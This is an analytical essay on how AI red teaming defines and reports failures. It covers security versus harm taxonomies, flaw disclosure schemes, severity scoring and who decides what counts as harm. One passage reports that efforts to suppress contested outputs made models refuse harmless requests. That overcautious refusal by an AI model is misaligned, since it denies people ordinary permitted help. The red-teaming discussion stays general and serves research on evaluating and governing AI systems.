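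This is sensible, but the two definitions cover only failures that involve an adversary. Security red teaming is about attacks, and content-based red teaming is about behaviour "under adversarial manipulation". Applied literally to the benefits office, the definitions cover the 15 leaks to attackers and the 10 abusive replies. They omit the five accidental leaks and the 30 cases of wrong advice, which together make up more than half the failures. NVIDIA's own practice is broader, as its earlier framework also covered unintentional bias. A company that copied only the definitions might not realise that it had left out non-adversarial failures.

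Another argument for separation is based on the definition of a vulnerability in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue managed by MITRE that gives each known software flaw an identifier. Under this definition, a vulnerability results from an exploitable weakness and damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. In a post about CVE and AI, NVIDIA argues that bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs don't meet the definition. It regards them as statistical properties of models that developers should deal with when they design an application.

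NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the flaw is in the application that let untrusted text reach it. The analogy works well for an assistant that gives a model too much access to company files, but less well for bias, because an application developer may have no practical way to remove a stereotype from someone else's model.

NVIDIA's list of things that aren't vulnerabilities also includes susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which is plainly a security concern. So this argument supports keeping software defects apart from model behaviour, but it doesn't show that security and harm to people belong in separate schemes.

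Qi and colleagues want security vulnerabilities and responsible-AI harms managed together, but they warn against conflating them. A team that cares mostly about attackers may reject a cheap safeguard because an expert can get around it, even if it would prevent many accidents. For example, someone determined to deceive people can remove the label from an AI-generated image, but the label still informs viewers when nobody has tried to remove it. A team that cares mostly about accidents may wrongly assume that a safeguard that works for ordinary users will also stop criminals.

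Whether the user was attacking the system may also matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable if it had no safeguards and its model caused harm. If it had followed best practice and a user deliberately broke through the safeguards, a court might decide that the company hadn't caused the harm. They stress that the law is unsettled, but a scheme that didn't record whether there was an attack would omit information lawyers would need.

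Publication raises a similar problem. According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because security information could expose its own weak points. The benefits office could help claimants protect themselves by announcing that its chatbot often misstates the housing rules, but publishing the exact prompt that extracts their records would help attackers.

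### How people report flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

Software companies have developed coordinated vulnerability disclosure over about 30 years. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the vendor privately, and the vendor gets time to fix it before the public learns the details. Cattell and colleagues argue that this process doesn't work for many AI failures. A biased model may fall outside the definition of a vulnerability, and a company can update an online model without telling anyone, leaving researchers unable to reproduce the failure.

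The CVE catalogue of security vulnerabilities rarely covered even attacks on machine learning. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues found that MITRE recognised only two machine-learning entries in the catalogue. Researchers who had fooled Cylance's malware detector received an official vulnerability note but no CVE identifier.

Cattell and colleagues propose "coordinated flaw disclosure". They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, whether or not anyone could exploit it. The developer would have to publish a detailed account of what the model is and isn't for. Someone who thought they had found a flaw would compare the model's behaviour with this account and submit evidence, which an automated process would help check.

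Disputes would go to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues give two reasons for having one. A person could make a fair model look biased by submitting only its worst outputs, and a company could dismiss a valid complaint by insisting that the error rate was normal. An outsider often can't tell which has happened. A panel that could see the model's overall performance would be better able to decide, though even that might not always be enough.

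A company could try to avoid complaints by describing its model's scope narrowly. The benefits office might state that its chatbot covers only housing payments and reject every complaint about its advice on disability payments. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the scope expand when people commonly use a model in ways its developer didn't foresee. But a harm the developer openly intended still wouldn't count, as with a product specification.

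Organisers tried the process at DEF CON in 2024. Participants received documents describing the model's intent and scope, submitted statistical evidence, and could take disputes to a panel. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says this showed that the approach is feasible on a large scale. Avijit Ghosh was a lead author of both papers, so this assessment isn't independent. A weekend event also can't show whether companies would accept a panel's decisions about their commercial products.

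Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI failures, run by developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases, and found that they accept different kinds of report. Google's reward programme for security researchers recognises four categories of prompt attack but covers only three of them, and sends content violations elsewhere. OpenAI has separate forms for content and vulnerabilities. People who find a failure may therefore have to classify it correctly before they can report it.

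The researchers built a single form that accepts all of these reports. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that could violate an explicit *or implicit* policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition could include a harm that the developer's own documents permit. The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the answers determine which questions come next. Another question identifies child sexual abuse material, and the form's instructions are to report this to the proper authorities instead.

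These questions suit the benefits office rather well. The accidental leaks haven't harmed anyone yet because the chatbot hasn't launched, but someone with bad intent could probably learn to trigger them. The form would therefore require the details a security team needs, even though the original conversation involved no attacker. Wrong housing advice would get two answers of "no" and would presumably count as a hazard, which the researchers define as conditions that may lead to harm.

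The form accepts reports of both kinds of failure but describes them with separate lists, taking types of flaw from OWASP's top tens and types of harm from the AIAAIC taxonomy. This seems a good compromise, because the reporter doesn't have to choose between the two. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws. They haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The companies that receive the reports can also still decide that a failure isn't their problem.

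### AVID's retreat from the word "vulnerability"

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit, has tried to cover both kinds of failure from the start. Its taxonomy has three domains: security, ethics and performance. According to AVID's *Base Classes*, which describes an earlier design, one entry could have tags from several domains, so an accidental leak could be recorded as both a security failure and an ethical one.

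In AVID, a "vulnerability" was a general problem and a "report" was an occurrence of it. AVID also graded reports by how much quantitative evidence they contained. An "issue" rested on one example or a handful, such as a single stereotyped picture. A "measurement" had a quantitative evaluation behind it, so a count over many pictures would probably qualify. The grades let readers see how strong the evidence was, which lists of AI failures often don't show.

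AVID has since become more cautious. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announces 277 new reports but says the database will add no new "vulnerabilities" for the time being, because people haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This is unusual for a vulnerability database, but it lets AVID keep collecting evidence while the dispute continues.

AVID has also stopped treating its own taxonomy as the only one. Its *Taxonomy Library* lets people classify the same records under other schemes. Majumdar explains that a security team may want severity scores, a policy team may want regulatory categories, and an engineer may want to know the stage of development.

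This approach needs less agreement than a common definition, but it can't ensure that the database covers both kinds of failure equally. Many of the new reports are existing CVE entries, and Majumdar's three examples of the new scope are all security flaws in software. The new release also includes red-team results from tools such as garak. Software can easily import failures that already have an identifier and a standard format, but someone would usually have to write up bad advice given to a claimant from scratch.

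### Severity scores

A company that records both kinds of failure together still has to decide which to fix first. For ordinary vulnerabilities, many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily someone could exploit it and what they could then do. The base score is zero if the flaw has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The wrong advice at the benefits office would therefore score zero even if it caused a claimant to lose her rent money, unless somebody stretched "integrity" to include giving correct answers.

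In 2023, Microsoft extended its severity ratings to AI and presented the change as an addition to its existing categories, many of which already applied (Microsoft, 2023). For example, stealing a model's weights from a badly configured storage account was already "Information Disclosure". Microsoft says its current guidance rates attempts to manipulate a model's replies by their security impact and assesses "content-related issues" separately. So although Microsoft's red team records both kinds of failure in one ontology, the company doesn't rate them on one severity scale.

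OWASP is developing AIVSS, a score for AI agents that was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026. OWASP's document for it is about security risks, such as those that arise when an agent can use tools. Spektion, a security company, says the calculation starts from the CVSS score of a published CVE and adjusts it for what the agent can do, the threat and any protections in place. If that is right, the score can help a company see that a flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can send emails than in one that can't. But nearly all cases of bad advice and stereotyping have no CVE entry, so the calculation would have no starting point for them.

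Someone could invent a scale that covers everything, but its numbers would hide a difficult choice. To rank the benefits office's failures together, someone would have to decide how many claimants losing a week's money would be as bad as one woman's address reaching a violent man. Neither CVSS nor a count of failures provides a way to make that comparison. Two ranked lists, one for security and one for harm to people, would keep the choice visible to the managers who divide the budget.

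Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* recommends something close to this. It argues that CVSS suits many security findings in AI systems, while safety findings need scores based on outcomes and tailored to each customer. Intigriti runs bug bounty programmes and has a commercial interest in how companies score findings. Tailoring still makes sense, because a false statement matters more from a benefits office than from a game. But the customer is the organisation that runs the chatbot, so the benefits office would decide how serious its own bad advice was, and the claimants who relied on it would have no say.

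## Who decides what counts as harm

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that harm categories are value judgements, and that companies that test AI models often make these judgements in private.

### Categories improvised inside companies

According to Gillespie and his co-authors, companies began red teaming generative models while their design teams were still working out which harms to look for, so red teams had to make up their own lists. AI companies readily admit that their models will sometimes produce harmful content, but they much less often explain how they decide what is harmful or why their own staff should decide.

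Social media companies similarly learned about harmful posts from user complaints, bad press and chance discoveries, and many first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge them. An early rule for moderators was "Feel bad? Take it down". The employees weren't much like the platforms' users worldwide, and companies often underestimated harms to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. The companies' secrecy about these judgements later became a political liability.

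The categories are also much the same, including hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and misinformation. But the comparison is still an analogy. The essay reports no new study and uses no internal information from Microsoft, where all four researchers work. It concedes that outsiders have too little access to commercial red teams to know which harms those teams neglect.

Red teams may be worse placed than moderators to notice harms that nobody anticipated. A moderator sees whatever people post or report. Before a product's release, a red team sees only what its own prompts bring out, so a harm that nobody on the team thinks of may never appear. Users can complain after release, but Gillespie and colleagues say it isn't clear how a "thumbs down" in ChatGPT gets back to the designers.

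Companies have also used outside testers. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, though most came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the field that grew out of content moderation. Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowdworkers both attack an early model and judge its replies. Employees have more secure jobs than crowdworkers, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment or talk publicly about what they find.

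### What public events open up

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from the institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance studied what happens when organisers invite the public to test AI systems. They conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They ask whose interests red teaming protects, who gets to define problematic behaviour, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

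The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON competition removed technical barriers so that novices, and even children, could join in. Gillespie and colleagues say this brought in a wider range of people than most company red teams have. But the organisers had already written the challenges, so the event widened the group of testers much more than the group that defined failure.

A related criticism from Singh and colleagues is that public events let people evaluate only systems that companies have already built. At such an event, claimants could show that the benefits chatbot misstates the housing rules, but they couldn't decide whether a chatbot should have access to their records. Singh and colleagues want the public to have a say earlier, and they call for a wider discussion of how much safety people can reasonably expect, starting from harms in everyday life. They also credit the events with teaching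 people how AI models fail.

Public events also depend on the companies, which control access to the models and choose whether to act on the results. Organising volunteers takes a lot of work, and Gillespie and colleagues see no obvious way to do it on a larger scale. They warn that asking members of marginalised groups to explain their marginalisation can easily become exploitative. For example, a disabled volunteer might spend an unpaid afternoon getting a model to insult disabled people, and the company could then decide that the insults were acceptable.

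### Who red teamers think they are protecting

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who carry out, manage or research red teaming. All of them worked in China, most were in their twenties and only two were women. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers. One said people who easily believe others, another said teenagers, and a third said only the customers of her company's shopping platform.

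Few of them had used research on real users to decide what counted as harm. One tried to imagine the user's point of view and asked the model questions from that perspective. Another worked for a company that recruited especially aggressive users to join its professional testers. That probably helped the company imitate attackers, but it wouldn't show what frightens or misleads a vulnerable person.

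Some interviewees worked from a definition of harm that someone else had already set. One helped test a government chatbot using a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion. The testers wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. At a social media company, each of four team members watched for different keywords, and their meetings covered only those keywords. A list like this gives a clear result, but a chatbot could encourage a teenager to starve herself without using any of the listed words.

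A manager at an education company took a broader view. Because the company's users were schoolchildren, his team tested for misleading content that it called "not good" instead of "harmful". The teams' differences seem to have come more from their employers and products than from any argument about what harm is.

Managers sometimes chose reviewers for reasons other than their judgement. One woman told Ren and colleagues that her company had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women. She said men had complained that the work affected their lives, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is one account of one company, but it suggests that the people who define harm in practice may be those who stay in the job.

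Testers may also fail to get anyone to act on the harm they find. An outsourced tester described breaking into a weather prediction system and pausing its sensors. The managers, who wanted the defenders to win, were furious and ordered the team to stop. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers may have fixed the problems instead, but they often published too little for anyone to check.

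### Harm to a generic user

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had backgrounds in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the findings apply more to academic research than to product testing. They still matter for products because other researchers and companies can reuse public datasets, along with the definitions of harm built into them.

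The interviewees tended to judge risk for a generic population, without asking how it might differ for children or older people. Most also studied single prompts, and only three reported techniques for conversations with several turns. A chatbot might give a sensible answer to one question about dieting but encourage a teenager's eating disorder over a week of conversation. A test that combined a generic user with a single prompt would miss this harm because it would account for neither the user's age nor the rest of the conversation.

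Personal judgement entered the datasets in other ways. One researcher included mostly illegal suggestions because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a dataset about stigmas, asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept only the examples that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. These choices may well be sensible, but someone who downloads one of these datasets can't easily see what its creators left out.

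Other interviewees weren't sure what to count as harm. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Another asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would damage his eyes. The English reply sarcastically predicted blindness, while the Chinese reply told him not to worry, a difference that testing in only one language would have missed.

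None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One of them thought they should, and pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

### Agreed and contested risks

Feffer and colleagues separate the easier cases from the harder ones by whether people agree about the risk. They call leaked private data a "consentive" risk because people share a view of its definition and danger, so nobody needs to know the context to judge an output. Hate speech is a "dissentive" risk because people may disagree about its definition or seriousness. They accept that real risks fall on a spectrum between the two.

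One survey found that most of the papers it covered dealt only with contested risks. It argues that researchers have put too much effort into these, since the same output may be acceptable in another setting. Attempts to suppress such outputs have also made models refuse harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke. These refusals are a real problem, but a risk can be contested because it falls on a minority whom other people don't believe. If a red team ignored every contested risk, it would in effect side with those who see no harm.

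Agreed and contested risks need different tests. Software can often check for an agreed risk, as with the fake card number at DEF CON. For a contested risk, the team has to state whose definition it is using and in what setting, choose raters who understand that setting, and report how much the raters disagree.

Suppose the benefits chatbot asks a disabled claimant whether she has really tried to find work, and 20 people judge the chatbot's reply.

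| Raters | Number | Call the reply demeaning |
|---|---|---|
| Have never claimed benefits | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| Have claimed benefits | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| All | 20 | 5 (25%) |

A majority verdict would pass the reply. Now suppose the panel had 15 claimants and five other people, and each group objected at the same rate as before:

15 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.07 ≈ 12 of 20, or about 60%

The reply would now fail, although nobody had changed their mind. The figures don't establish which group is right, but a report that gave only the majority verdict would hide the disagreement and the fact that whoever picked the panel had largely decided the result.

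People can agree that something is dangerous and still be unable to recognise it. Almost everyone would call a working recipe for poison gas dangerous, but very few could tell a working recipe from a useless one. Feffer and colleagues' distinction is about whether people agree on the risk, so a team also has to ask who is competent to judge the output.

### When a model plays the stakeholders

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, tried using language models to stand in for the people affected by three imagined systems: one that blocks suspicious bank transactions, one that decides whether a patient needs surgery, and a self-driving vehicle. GPT-4o listed the stakeholders for each system, such as surgeons, patients and family members. The researchers then used IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, which relies on a language model, to pick out the risks relevant to each role.

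Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, the researchers rephrased each description in six ways. They kept a risk for a role only if it appeared under every wording that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict whenever any two roles differed on whether something was a risk.

| System | Roles | Risks considered | Risks with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
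| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |

Naming a different role clearly changed the model's output. In the medical case, for example, family members and patients had a higher share of risks than most other roles. But the researchers didn't ask any actual surgeons, patients or relatives, so the percentages don't show how often real people disagree.

The way the study counts conflicts also makes them likely. If each of nine roles had a 10% chance of flagging a particular risk at random, the chance that they wouldn't all agree would be:

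1 − 0.9⁹ − 0.1⁹ ≈ 61%

The rule about rewording should remove some random flags, but it can also create disagreements. If a risk appeared under all six wordings for surgeons but only five for patients, the study would record a disagreement between the two roles. Running the same role twice and counting how often the two runs disagreed would have given a useful baseline.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may not capture real situations, and they suggest adding feedback from real stakeholders. Their tool could still be useful early on. For example, a hospital's red team might use it and realize they had forgotten patients' families, and could then ask some families directly.

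### The case for law, specifications and experts

There are good reasons to leave definitions of harm to institutions. A volunteer at a weekend event answers to nobody for what they decide is harmful. In a democracy, by contrast, voters can remove the legislators who define a harm, anyone can read the statute, and people can argue about its meaning in court. A UK service that takes its categories from the Online Safety Act can explain where they came from. One of the 22 dataset researchers similarly tested models against requirements in the EU's AI Act.

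A published product specification has some of the same advantages. The company writes it, but customers can read it before they buy and complain when the product doesn't meet it. That makes it more accountable than a tester's private sense of what seems bad.

The case for experts is even stronger for the most severe risks. Judging whether a model has helped someone make a nerve agent takes a chemist's knowledge, which a crowd lacks. Inviting a crowd to try could also spread the information that the test is meant to contain. Anthropic did not publish the specific results of its national security red teaming because it considered them too sensitive.

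Open participation has practical problems too. Recruiting people takes time, which a company may not have if it urgently needs to fix a dangerous product. Those who take part may not represent the people at risk. For example, few benefits claimants are likely to attend a hacker conference. Feffer and colleagues add that crowdworkers lack time, computing power and relevant expertise, but also warn of bias in how companies select experts.

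These institutions also have limits. A company may do no more than the law requires. An engineer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators would probably go after the worst offender. Legal definitions are also only as accountable as the government behind them. The tester with the long list of sensitive terms said that public affairs professionals helped look for content that went against official ideology. A user might reasonably think the harm lay in suppressing such content, not in the content itself.

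Experts may not know how people will react to a machine. At a company building a therapy chatbot, psychologists advised on training and testing, but only users could show what it was like to get therapy from one. Although the questionnaires the psychologists used were sound, users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them, and the company had to shorten them.

On balance, it makes sense for different people to make different decisions. A chemist should judge the recipe for poison gas, and claimants should have a large say in whether a question about their disability is demeaning. The law can set a minimum standard for both. A red team can work this way without a public vote, but it needs to admit that expertise in chemistry or computer security gives no special authority to decide what is demeaning.

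Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that evaluators should consult a broad range of people before testing, while still defining the problem and its setting. They point to a process from the Alan Turing Institute that starts by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. Their position paper gives reasons for consulting early but no results. Still, doing so would answer part of the complaint about speed, because the benefits office could talk to 20 claimants while drafting its categories. It would still have to choose the 20, and the claimants with the most serious problems might be the hardest to reach.

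Feffer and colleagues suggest that red teams mix experts with people who have no technical background, and insiders with outsiders. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to launch the product, while an external team may recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it. Feffer and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose what their red teams recommended and how they responded.

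### Does wider participation change the findings?

Different people probably notice different harms, but these studies offer only weak evidence of it. The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined come closest to a comparison. Teams of experts explored different risks from teams of crowdworkers or event attendees, and in more detail. The crowdworkers and attendees tended to go for easy successes.

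The experts also had much more time. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, and experts sometimes got versions of a model without its safeguards. The crowds had short time limits and only ordinary access. The difference in findings could therefore be due to working conditions rather than who the testers were. None of the six exercises gave a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of resources, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The comparison between STAR and earlier exercises has a similar weakness.

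The interviews contain a few more direct examples. One of the Chinese testers said his company had surveyed users about false weather and disaster alerts and found that older people who received a single false alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A tester might have called that alert a minor error, so asking users apparently changed how serious the harm looked. This illustrates what participation could add, but it is one man's summary of a survey, without any figures.

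Ren and colleagues also report that women were more aware of harms related to fairness, while male colleagues sometimes dismissed them. The study included only two women, so this pattern needs further research before it can be applied to red teamers in general.

A better test would separate two claims. The first is that different people judge the same output differently, which researchers could check by showing identical replies to several groups. The second is that different people provoke different failures. Testing this would require teams that differ only in their members' backgrounds.

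Neither result would settle who should decide. If claimants objected to twice as many of the chatbot's replies as the office's staff did, the office would know its definition left out much of what bothered claimants. But it would still have to decide whether to change the definition, and claimants would still need a way to hold it to that decision.
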